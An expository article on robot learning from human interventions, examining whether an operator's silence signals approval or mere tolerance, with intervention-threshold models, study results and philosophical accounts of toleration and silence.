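# Tolerance versus approval in reading robot operators' silence

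## Supervised robots and the record an operator leaves

Learning from interventions is a branch of robot learning in which a person, the operator, watches a robot attempt a task and takes control or stops it when it behaves badly enough. This supervision produces data for training the robot. Researchers have applied the method to cars, tabletop robot arms and, more recently, two-armed robots that fold laundry and make espresso. Its appeal is mostly practical, since nobody has to write down a formula for good driving or folding, and the operator only has to act when something is going wrong.

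For the rest of the session, the operator watches and could intervene but does not. These silent stretches often make up most of the data, and many training methods treat them as a sign that the robot behaved well. But an operator who settles for "good enough" also stays silent when the robot's behavior is barely passable. How much a robot can learn from silence, and whether it can exceed the operator's standard, depends on how well "not bad enough to stop" can stand in for "good".

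### A supervised session

The robot acts on its own by default. The operator watches, in the room or over a video link, and intervenes when they see or expect trouble. They can take over, drive the robot out of trouble and hand control back, or they can halt it with an emergency stop.

The equipment varies a lot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, had a neural network drive a real car on a two-lane road with simulated obstacles. Their expert took control by turning a steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had operators watch a simulated robot arm in a web browser, hold down a smartphone button to take over, and move the phone to move the arm. In one task, the robot had to put a pod into a coffee machine. It tended to fail where the pod had to enter the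 slot, so operators typically took over near the slot, got the pod through, and let the robot carry on.

A phone isn't enough to control a robot hand with many joints, so in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator motion-capture gloves and foot pedals for triggering an intervention. The operator can take over fully, or can add small movements to the robot's own while the robot stays mostly in control. At the other extreme, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study the emergency stop alone, where the operator gives only a yes-or-no signal.

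In all of these, a person decides when to step in, and the meaning of silence depends on that. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), by contrast, software scores the robot's proposed movements and passes control to the operator when the score is poor. A stretch without a handover therefore reflects the software's score and is weak evidence about what the operator thought. Even when a person decides, silence means little unless that person is paying attention. Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020) point out in *Fighting Failures with FIRE* that the operator has to stay vigilant for an indefinite number of trials, and that even a vigilant operator reacts with a delay.

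### What the log holds

Robot controllers issue many commands a second. At 20 commands per second, a rate Mandlekar and colleagues use as an illustration, a 30-second task takes 600 steps, and the log has an entry for each one.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly typical format. Each entry holds what the robot sensed, the movement it made, a task reward (a number scoring that step), and a flag for who was acting: "demo" for a human demonstration recorded beforehand, "robot" for the robot acting alone, and "intv" for a human intervention. The human's movements during an intervention are the corrections, and a takeover occurs where the flag switches from "robot" to "intv". Liu and colleagues later put the steps just before each takeover into a separate "pre-intervention" class, reasoning that the robot was probably already going wrong by then.

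Every other entry with a "robot" flag is silence, the default when the operator presses nothing. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. A human was in control for about 40,000 of them, so roughly four fifths of the record is silence.

The log doesn't record how much the operator liked a silent step. In a supervised deployment, the task reward often can't supply this information, because the operator rescues failing attempts. All the recorded attempts in Liu and colleagues' setting therefore end in success, and methods that tried to infer from the rewards which actions were better struggled. The timing of interventions is then the most direct evidence of quality in the log, which is why so many methods rely on it.

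### States, policies and values

A few standard terms recur in everything that follows. Take a robot that loads a dishwasher.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including the plate in its gripper, the position of its arm, and the dishes already in the rack. The robot observes the state only through cameras and joint sensors, and the operator may see things it does not. An *action* is what the robot does next. In a real controller that is a tiny motion of the joints, but for illustration, placing a plate can count as one action. A *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and is usually a neural network. Policies are often partly random, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$.

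A *reward* is a number attached to a step that measures how well the task is going. In *reinforcement learning*, the robot uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much total reward as possible. Someone has to supply the reward, which can be hard. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous car. A reward for short travel times is easy to write, but an equation for safe driving is not, and different passengers would want different equations.

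Rewards describe single steps, and a robot has to care about consequences. The *action value*, written $Q$, is the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\text{expected value of }\ r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\ \text{ after taking } a \text{ in } s$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the present step, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and so on. The factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot leans a plate against its neighbor so that it blocks the next slot. The plate is in the rack, so the immediate reward may be the same as for a tidy placement, but the action value is lower because the next plate will be harder to fit.

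*Behavior cloning* does without rewards. The robot gets a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of states paired with actions, normally from human demonstrations, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make those actions as probable as possible:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s)\right]$$

In this plain form, every action in the dataset counts equally as a right answer. That is reasonable when an expert produced all of them, but it is a much bigger assumption when the dataset includes actions the robot took while an operator watched.

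### Why imitation drifts, and what DAgger did about it

A well-known weakness of behavior cloning is that mistakes compound. The expert's demonstrations cover the states an expert gets into. When the cloned policy makes a small mistake, it lands in a state slightly outside that range, where it has less relevant training data, so it makes a larger mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, the task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^{2}\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ arises because there are $T$ chances to make the first slip, and the other because the robot may then be lost for up to $T$ further steps.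 With an error rate of one in a thousand over 600 steps, $T^{2}\epsilon$ is 360, so the guarantee allows the policy to do badly for more than half the task. If mistakes did not compound, the same error rate would give $T\epsilon = 0.6$. This is the worst case, and most tasks are less severe, but some problems do behave this way.

In their kart-racing experiment, adding more laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert (a planning program) always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the training data had no examples of a player right up against one. The cloned player would end up in that position and stay stuck.

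Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects expert answers in the states the robot itself gets into:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken.
4. Add the labeled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

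The extra cost then grows like $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that arise in training. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the growth is roughly linear in $T$. In the kart game, after 15 rounds of about one lap each, DAgger had produced a driver that never fell off the track.

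Step 3 of DAgger is a problem, at least when the expert is human. For the 30-second task above, someone would have to supply 600 labels for every attempt. The labels would also be poor because, as Ablett and colleagues note, a person labeling after the fact gets no feedback on whether a movement was too large or too small. In one version of DAgger, the expert does some of the driving during step 2, with control passing back and forth at random. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is hard on people too, because their inputs only sometimes take effect, which feels like lag in the controls and leads them to overcorrect.

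### HG-DAgger and the discarded silence

HG-DAgger (2018), the "human-gated" variant that Kelly and colleagues proposed, leaves the timing to the human. They assume that the expert has in mind a *permitted set* $\mathcal{P}$ of states that are safe enough. While the car is inside $\mathcal{P}$, the learning policy drives. When it leaves, the expert takes over, brings it back, and has uninterrupted control in the meantime. In symbols, a gate $g(x)$ equals 1 when the state $x$ lies outside $\mathcal{P}$ and 0 otherwise, and the policy that actually drives is

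$$\pi(x)=g(x)\,\pi_{H}(x)+\bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,\pi_{N}(o)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_N$ is the learner (the "novice") and $o$ is the learner's observation of $x$.

Only the steps with $g=1$ go into the training set. The learner clones these corrections and the initial demonstrations, and the stretches in which the expert let it drive contribute nothing to the policy. Over the first 5,000 samples recorded on the test car, the policy trained this way had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavior-cloned policy had one collision and six departures. These counts are small and come from five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as only suggestive. They also warn that the method does not suit settings where a human cannot quickly spot danger and react to it.

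Researchers have continued to use HG-DAgger. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the laundry and espresso robots with a form of human-gated takeover, and Teegavarapu and colleagues ran HG-DAgger as a baseline in November 2026.

The one real advantage of discarding an operator's silence is that nobody can misread it. HG-DAgger needs the operator to be right about how to recover, but it assumes nothing about how good the robot's behavior was between takeovers. However, this leaves most of the session unused. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but much less so for improving subtler qualities such as overall speed. Stepping in is disruptive, so operators don't take over just because a robot is folding a shirt a bit slowly. Their own system can keep both the corrections and the autonomous stretches.

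Later methods that use silence do so in three main ways. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, treats the robot's behavior during silence as good enough and constrains a learned score function to place it on the acceptable side of a threshold. Mandlekar and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, keep the robot's actions during silence in the training set alongside the corrections, and train the next policy to copy both. *RLIF*, by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy on that reward.

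### Three ways to place a plate

All three uses depend on an interpretation of the operator's silence, and a small example shows why that is difficult. The dishwasher robot is holding a plate over the rack. In this state its policy takes one of three actions, and the operator intervenes if the action's value is below 5.

| Placement | Probability under the policy | Action value | Operator's response |
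|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20% | 10 | Silence |
| Clumsy but safe | 50% | 6 | Silence |
| Drop | 30% | 0 | Intervention |

Suppose the operator never misjudges a placement, always sees a drop coming in time to catch the plate, and never steps in without a reason. Real operators are much less reliable, but the difficulty arises even with a perfect one.

Over 100 plates, the log will hold about 30 corrections, in which the operator takes over and shows how to rescue a plate that was about to fall, and about 70 silent placements. Around 20 of the silent placements are clean and 50 are clumsy, but all of them carry the same "robot" flag. The log doesn't contain the action values in the table.

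The operator has plainly rejected the drops. But as Pronovost and colleagues observe, an intervention only indicates that a behavior should not continue, and a robot can avoid interventions in many ways that are still far from the best. Clumsy placement is one of them. An operator who thinks the placement is fine and one who dislikes every crooked plate but doesn't find it worth getting up for would leave the same log, so the log can't show whether the operator approves of the clumsy placements or only tolerates them.

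## What makes an operator step in

The dishwasher operator intervened whenever the value of a placement fell below 5. Real operators don't have such a number in mind, and researchers have modeled them with several rules. The same clumsy placement passes under some of these rules and triggers a takeover under others.

Under any of these rules, the *tolerance threshold* is the point of badness at which the operator intervenes. The rules differ in how they measure badness:

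| Threshold | The operator intervenes when |
|---|---|
| Fixed floor | $Q(s,a_r) < f$ |
| Allowed gap | $Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_r) > \delta$ |
| Gap that repays the effort | $Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_r) > c$ |
| Lack of progress | $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k}) < \eta$ |

Here $a_r$ is the robot's action, $a_h$ is what the operator would do instead, $f$ is the floor, $\delta$ is the shortfall the operator tolerates, and $c$ is the effort of taking over, in the same units as value. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the total future reward expected from state $s$ if a competent policy acts from then on, so the last rule measures how much the robot's situation has improved over the past $k$ steps. All four rules assume that the operator sees what the robot is doing, but operators also stay silent when their attention lapses or their camera view is limited.

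### One behavior, four verdicts

An operator who applies a fixed floor does not consider what else the robot could have done. Pronovost and colleagues describe a simulated lander whose supervisor triggers an emergency stop only when the craft descends too fast near the ground. A lander that hovers forever never does this, so the supervisor stays silent. A supervisor who watched for progress would have stopped it.

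An operator who uses an allowed gap compares the robot's action with an alternative. Suppose a clean placement is worth 10 and a clumsy one 6, so the gap is 4. An operator with a floor of 5 lets the clumsy placement pass, but one who allows a gap of 3 takes over. Now suppose the plate is already slipping, the best rescue anyone could manage is worth 4, and the robot is about to do something worth 3.5. The operator with the floor takes over, while the one with the allowed gap doesn't, because stepping in could improve the outcome by at most 0.5.

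Luo and colleagues used the allowed gap to simulate operators for RLIF. Their operator intervenes with a probability $\beta$ of around 0.95 when the gap exceeds $\delta$, and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise, so about one acceptable step in twenty still draws an intervention. A smaller $\delta$ makes the operator stricter. They also separated judgment from skill by using one policy to supply the values and another, possibly much worse, to supply $a_h$. One odd result is that an operator who judges well but acts clumsily will leave a clumsy placement alone, since their own would be no better. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not represent real people well.

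In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), the operator steps in only if their own action beats the one they expect from the robot by more than $c$, the effort of taking over. If $c$ never changes, it is equivalent to the allowed gap. The two predict different behavior when the effort varies. With the controller in hand, $c$ might be 1, and the operator corrects the clumsy placement. From the other side of the kitchen, $c$ might be 5, and the same operator doesn't step in. An operator with a fixed allowed gap of 3 would take over both times. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned $c$ to keep interventions below 30%, so its value there doesn't measure anyone's actual effort.

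Suppose the robot holds a plate over the right slot and dithers, moving it slightly left and right. If each step of delay reduces value by 1%, a dithering step is worth 9.9, compared with 10 for placing the plate at once. With any plausible floor, gap or effort cost, the operator wouldn't step in over a difference that small. The difference is small because each value is calculated as if the robot will act competently from the next step onward, when in fact it will dither again. An operator who looks back over a longer period sees that the plate still hasn't been placed, and takes over.

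### Satisficers and reluctant maximizers

An operator who lets a crooked plate pass may be *satisficing*, or accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) with a person selling a house, who regards any price of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon considers the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case, the seller takes the first satisfactory offer.

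In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gives a general account of how people choose when they have to search for their options. They form an aspiration about how good an option should be and stop searching as soon as they find one that meets it. This takes far less knowledge and calculation than finding the best option, which Simon saw as the main point of the theory.

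The fixed floor is satisficing in this sense, and so is the progress threshold, which applies the standard to the rate of improvement. The operator doesn't need to know the best action in either case. The allowed gap fits Simon's definition less well, since an operator who can judge the gap already has a better action in mind and lets the robot's action pass anyway. One reason to let it pass is the effort of taking over. An operator who steps in only when the gain exceeds that effort is still maximizing, with effort counted against the gain.

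But a maximizer can behave exactly like a satisficer. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each future offer is. On any given day, it equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and setting later prices optimally. Like a satisficer, this seller accepts the first offer above the acceptance price. A satisficer who starts high and adjusts by feel could end up at the same price and accept the same offer. Simon allows in the lecture that, in the long run, satisficing with adjustable aspirations might even be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included.

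Satisficers and maximizers can also act alike at the dishwasher. A satisficer with a floor of 5 accepts clean and clumsy placements and steps in to prevent drops. A maximizer who loses 5 by taking over does the same, because correcting a clumsy placement gains only 4 and preventing a drop gains 10. Their logs are identical. Telling them apart requires changing something that only one of them cares about, such as the effort of taking over. If both already had the controller in their hands, the maximizer would start correcting clumsy placements, and the satisficer wouldn't.

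### When eight people took over

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared rules of this kind with recordings of real people. In the Q-OIL study, eight participants each supervised a robot while it was still learning three simulated tasks. This produced 24 training runs, with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps in total. The participants, who were all familiar with operating robots remotely, watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its values to score every moment of the recordings.

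Momentary action value, measured as the value of the robot's action divided by that of the reference policy's action in the same state, was nearly the same at takeovers as during silence. The change in state value over the preceding steps separated the two much better. Takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the state value had leveled off or fallen. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

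Part of the first result probably follows from arithmetic. When the only reward comes from finishing the task, an action's value depends on how many steps remain afterwards. With their discount factor of 0.99, an action that wastes one step keeps 99% of the best action's value, so the ratio stays close to 1 unless one tiny motion does a lot of damage. The result therefore counts against operators who react to individual motor commands, but it is less informative about operators who compare whole placements.

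Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a progress-based model of when people intervene. In the notation used above, it is

$$\Pr(\text{takeover at } t)=\begin{cases}p_1 & \text{if } V^{*}(s_t)-V^{*}(s_{t-k})<\eta\\[2pt] p_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V^{*}$ is the state value under the reference policy, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities of a takeover with and without a lack of progress. They searched over stretches of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted the recorded takeovers. The winner was a stretch of 9 steps and a threshold of −0.158.

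Because the threshold of −0.158 is negative, a robot that hovers in place, making zero progress, is still above it. Taken literally, the fitted rule makes a takeover more likely only after the situation has become clearly worse, on a scale where success is worth 1. A robot that advances slowly stays well above the threshold. This fits Amin and colleagues' observation that operators don't take over just because a robot folds a shirt slowly, and it means silence may carry very little information about speed.

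Reaction time could also explain the whole pattern. At 20 commands per second, 9 steps take just under half a second, close to the time a person needs to notice a mistake and react. An operator who responded slightly late to one bad action would produce much the same pattern, with an ordinary action at the moment of takeover and a drop in value shortly before it. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention that corrections can lag behind the robot's behavior, but they interpret the pattern as stagnation.

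On recordings held out from the fitting, the progress model caught 61% of the moments at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on momentary action value caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were right. Flagging at random, at the true intervention rate, gave about 8% on both measures. The progress model therefore predicts takeovers best, but momentary value also carries some information.

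Four participants supervised the training of six learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the exercise with simulated operators. The progress-based operator produced the same ranking as the human participants, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other simulated operators did not, and the one based on momentary value made HG-DAgger look too good. Simulating the wrong threshold may therefore lead a researcher to choose a worse algorithm.

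A perfect match has a 1 in 720 chance of occurring by luck if all orderings are equally likely, so it deserves some weight. But it is a single ranking of six algorithms, two of them variants of Q-OIL, and a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. The match supports using the model in place of people to test algorithms, which is weaker than the claim that people track progress in their heads.

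Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that eight people doing simulated tasks provide limited evidence, and they would like to study a larger and more diverse group working with real robots. They also describe participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the instructions to participants used similar words, those instructions account for some of the finding.

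### Patience depends on what the operator expects

Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted one threshold to all their participants, but *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that when people intervene varies with their expertise. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behavior until they intervened. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until closer to the point where the robot was actually stuck. Only five participants counted as experienced, and differences between the tunnels affected timing more than expertise did.

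Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer waits to familiarity, since people who know how the robot behaves give it more time to recover. Novices may therefore step in sooner without having stricter standards. Two operators could want the same thing from the robot and still differ in how long they wait, because they disagree about whether it will recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this kind of waiting among the things their model leaves out.

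A model from developmental psychology makes the role of expectations explicit. In 2025, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, modeled a parent watching a child struggle with a task. Each second the child either succeeds or fails, and the parent, who doesn't know how skilled the child is, lowers their estimate after each failure. Waiting has a cost $r_c$ per second. The parent gains more if the child succeeds alone ($r_{\text{success}}$) than from finishing the job themselves ($r_{\text{takeover}}$). Because the estimate $\hat p$ of success in the next second only falls while the child keeps failing, the best policy reduces to waiting as long as

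$$\hat p\,(r_{\text{success}}-r_{\text{takeover}})\ \ge\ r_c$$

Suppose the parent starts with $\hat p = 1/10$, and each failed second adds 1 to the denominator. If the child's success is worth 1 more than a takeover and the penalty for each second of waiting is 0.02, the parent steps in after 41 failed seconds. If the parent is in a hurry and the penalty is 0.04, they step in after 16.

This parent is maximizing the whole time, though from the outside they look as if they are following a progress threshold, stepping in because nothing has worked for 41 seconds. Takeovers that follow stalled progress, like those in the Q-OIL data, therefore don't show that operators are satisficing. Teegavarapu and colleagues cite the parent model as consistent with their own.

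Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behavior of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear, a job with 11 subtasks. Parents took over more often when the subtask was harder and when they thought the child was less capable. They took over less often if they had read a note saying that getting dressed builds skills such as problem-solving. The note is the best evidence of the three because the researchers assigned it at random. It changed what parents stood to gain from waiting, and their behavior shifted in the direction the maximizing model predicts. The capability ratings are weaker evidence because parents gave them after the session, and a parent who has just done most of the dressing may rate the child lower for that reason.

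If operators are like these parents, they should be more patient with a robot that improves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expected this but found the opposite. Their 60 participants watched a robot arm place colored shapes in matching holes, and corrected it by pushing the arm. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of its 64 trials for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half. When the robot's motions were direct or deliberately easy to read, participants corrected the competent robot earlier, with about 14 to 16% of its path left, compared with 4 to 5% for the weak one. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's impending failures and 11.3% of the weak robot's. They also corrected the competent robot more often when it was about to succeed (9.8% against 2.0%).

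Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to high expectations and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Simon similarly described aspirations that rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. But effort could also explain part of the difference. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials and the competent one in 16, so people supervising the weak robot had three times as many occasions to push a heavy arm, and may have let some errors go.

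The rates of missed and unnecessary corrections imply that when operators stayed silent, the weak robot had failed roughly a quarter of the time and the competent robot about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the competent one, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.

The parent study and the robot study measured different things, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Shachnai and colleagues counted how often parents took over in a task where the child was mostly just slow. Wang and colleagues measured how far a robot could head toward a visible mistake before someone stopped it. An operator could easily let a capable robot take its time but stop it quickly when it reaches for the wrong hole.

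We lack a study that measures one operator's threshold repeatedly as a robot improves. In Wang and colleagues' study, each participant saw only one level of competence, and the robot followed a script. Participants in the Q-OIL study supervised a robot that was learning, but a single fitted threshold can't show whether their standards changed. If standards rise with competence, a placement that operators let pass in the first week met a lower standard than one they let pass in the tenth.

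## Tolerance, approval and indifference

A threshold describes what an operator does about a robot's behavior, but not what the operator thinks of the behavior they let pass. An operator who ignores a crooked plate may approve of it, tolerate it or be indifferent to it.

*Approval* means the operator judges the robot's behavior to be good, not just good enough to leave alone. *Tolerance* means the operator lets the behavior pass despite judging it worse than it should be. *Indifference* means the operator considers the behavior neither better nor worse than the alternatives.

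Philosophers have studied tolerance closely, mostly because of religious conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, Rainer Forst divides tolerance into three components. The tolerant person objects to something as wrong or bad, but also has reasons to accept it that outweigh the objection without removing it. There is also a limit, beyond which the reasons to reject it are stronger. If the objection is missing, the attitude is indifference or affirmation, which people often mistake for tolerance. *Between Domination and Justice*, also by Forst, gives the example of a food's smell, which we say we tolerate only when something about it bothers us.

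The analysis of religious tolerance applies fairly well to a crooked plate. The reasons for acceptance can be mundane. Forst describes authorities that tolerated a minority because doing so caused the least trouble, and an operator who can't be bothered to cross the kitchen has a reason of the same kind. One of the tunnel supervisors studied by Jiang and colleagues showed all three components. This supervisor thought it was bad for the robot to be stuck against a wall, had a reason to wait because it sometimes got free by itself, and had a limit of 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in. Until the supervisor stepped in, the log would show only silence.

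The dishwasher operator could be silent for any of these reasons:

| What the robot does | What the operator thinks | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Stands the plate upright in its slot | This is how it should look | Approval |
| Leans the plate on its neighbor | Sloppy, but not worth a takeover | Tolerance |
| Fills the rack from the left | Left or right makes no difference | Indifference |
| Leans the plate while the takeover button is broken | Sloppy, and nothing can be done | Endurance |
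| Leans the plate while the operator reads a message | Nothing | None |

Endurance is on the list because Forst counts only voluntary restraint as toleration. He adds that people without the power to interfere can still be tolerant if they wouldn't use that power. By that standard, the operator with the broken button tolerates the plate if they would have left it alone with a working button.

Indifference usually concerns a choice between behaviors, while approval and tolerance concern one behavior at a time. An operator can therefore approve of filling the rack from the left, approve of filling it from the right, and be indifferent between the two.

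Forst draws two boundaries, one between what a person agrees with and what they find wrong but tolerable, and another between the tolerable and the intolerable. An operator's takeovers mark only the second, which lies at an action value of 5 in the dishwasher example. The operator may start to call a placement good at 7 or at 9, but the log doesn't record this point because they do nothing different there.

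### From silence to approval

To conclude from an operator's silence that they approved, one needs an argument like this:

1. The operator noticed the behavior.
2. The operator could have stepped in cheaply.
3. When those two things are true, the operator steps in on anything they don't judge to be good.
4. The operator did not step in.
5. So the operator judged the behavior to be good.

The argument is valid, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise is too. From the log, we can confirm only that the operator did not step in.

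Operators often fail to notice a robot's mistakes. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tunnels, the robot reached an intersection late in the mission and turned into a long passage it had already explored, ignoring a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few of the 27 participants recognized and corrected this, although their job was to help the robot explore efficiently. Some of the others may never have seen the wrong turn, because each run ended when the participant first intervened. Still, it is harder to notice that a smoothly moving robot is taking a wasteful route than that a robot is stuck against a wall.

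The same rule gave participants a reason not to step in, since they might have wanted to save their one intervention. The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his account of what silence can express on similar deterrents, though political ones. In *Two Concepts of Free Speech* (2018), he argues that when law and social norms protect people who speak out, their silence can convey that they are happy with things as they are. Without that protection, they may be silent out of fear, and the powerful can interpret their silence however they like. Under Mao or the Nazis, the authorities could present frightened people's silence as consent. The argument goes back to *Enfranchising Silence* (1994), and Pettit and Rae Langton have since debated how widely it applies.

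Pettit holds that dissent must be publicly protected, not just unpunished in practice, so that others know the silent person had nothing to fear. Similarly, if a company counts takeovers against its robot operators in performance reviews, the operators will let more of the robots' bad behavior pass. An engineer who trains a robot on the log without knowing about the reviews will then mistake their caution for contentment.

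But even when objecting has no downside, silence is only partial evidence of approval. Pettit describes the message of a protected silence both as being happy with the way things are and as being willing to accept a proposal. A tolerant person is willing to accept something without being happy with it.

Philosophers of language disagree about whether silence supports even the weaker conclusion. Sanford Goldberg holds that, unless special conditions apply, we may assume that a person who stays silent in a conversation doesn't reject what someone else said. Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence reconsidered*, answers that silence sometimes fails to communicate assent even when no such conditions apply. *Eloquent Silences* argues that people who use silence to communicate usually don't mean acceptance, as when a dissident stays silent while interrogators demand the names of other activists.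 These arguments concern conversation, and an operator watching a robot isn't in one, so they offer an analogy at most. Even if Goldberg is right, his principle would show only that the operator didn't reject the behavior.

The premise that operators step in on anything less than good is the weakest, because it can fail even when the others hold. An operator might never look away and already have the controller in hand, but accept any action worth at least 5. If the robot makes a clumsy placement worth 6, the operator notices it, thinks it mediocre, and could correct it with almost no effort, but does nothing. The conclusion is then false even though every other premise is true.

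Making takeovers easier doesn't fix this, because a satisficing operator's minimum standard doesn't depend on how much effort a takeover requires. Any of the four thresholds discussed earlier causes the same problem if it permits some behavior that is less than good.

We also can't tell which attitude an operator has from the fact that they satisfice. Simon's house seller may accept $16,000 without objection or accept it reluctantly. Silence can still show the more modest point that the operator didn't find the behavior unacceptable, provided that they step in on anything they do find unacceptable, would have noticed the behavior, and would have been free to act.

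### Trainers with different habits

People differ, partly out of habit, in whether they step in when behavior is less than good. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied people who could reward a software agent, punish it or do nothing. Dog trainers often give treats for correct behavior and ignore mistakes, so their silence suggests the dog got something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only punishes suggests the dog got it right.

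In their model, a trainer judges whether an action was correct and gets this wrong with probability $\epsilon$. The trainer then stays silent with probability $\mu^{+}$ if they judged the action correct, and $\mu^{-}$ if they judged it incorrect. This gives

$$\Pr(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\epsilon)\mu^{+}+\epsilon\mu^{-}$$

$$\Pr(\text{silence}\mid\text{incorrect})=\epsilon\mu^{+}+(1-\epsilon)\mu^{-}$$

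In one set of simulations, Loftin and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.05$ and gave a reward-focused trainer $\mu^{+}=0.1$ and $\mu^{-}=0.9$. That trainer is silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones, so silence is evidence of a mistake, being about six times as likely after an incorrect action. For a punishment-focused trainer, the percentages are swapped, and silence is equally strong evidence of a correct action. A balanced trainer is silent after 10% of actions, whether correct or incorrect, so silence is uninformative.

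In experiments by Loftin and colleagues, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase off a rat. Of 227 training sessions, 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 mostly silent. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, which probably explains the preference for rewards. Paid online workers mostly used the balanced style, but they also rarely used the punishment-focused one (4 of 519 sessions). So when people can both praise and punish, hardly anyone chooses the style in which silence means "correct". Robot operators who can only intervene have to use that style because they have no way to praise.

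Loftin and colleagues also built an algorithm that infers how a trainer uses silence. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is correct, the algorithm uses the trainer's silences to interpret silences elsewhere. In a study in which 26 people completed at least one training session, it learned the behavior perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence.

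In simulations, learning depended heavily on how the algorithm interpreted silence. With a punishment-focused trainer in a grid world, an algorithm that ignored silence needed 191 steps on average to identify the intended behavior. An algorithm that was given the trainer's habit needed 51, and one that had to infer it needed 76. An algorithm that assumed the opposite habit failed to learn in most runs.

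Habits can also change partway through a session. In the first volunteer study, about 15% of sessions began with one strategy and ended with another. One participant at first rewarded every correct response and ignored mistakes, then rewarded correct responses only at random. Silence therefore indicated a mistake early in that session, but was almost meaningless later.

These results make a good case that a learner that knows the trainer's habit can use silence to tell right actions from wrong ones. They don't address the difference between good and passable actions, because the model has a single correct action for each situation. A dog that runs to the wrong edge of the screen is wrong. A clumsy but safe placement would have to count as either correct or incorrect.

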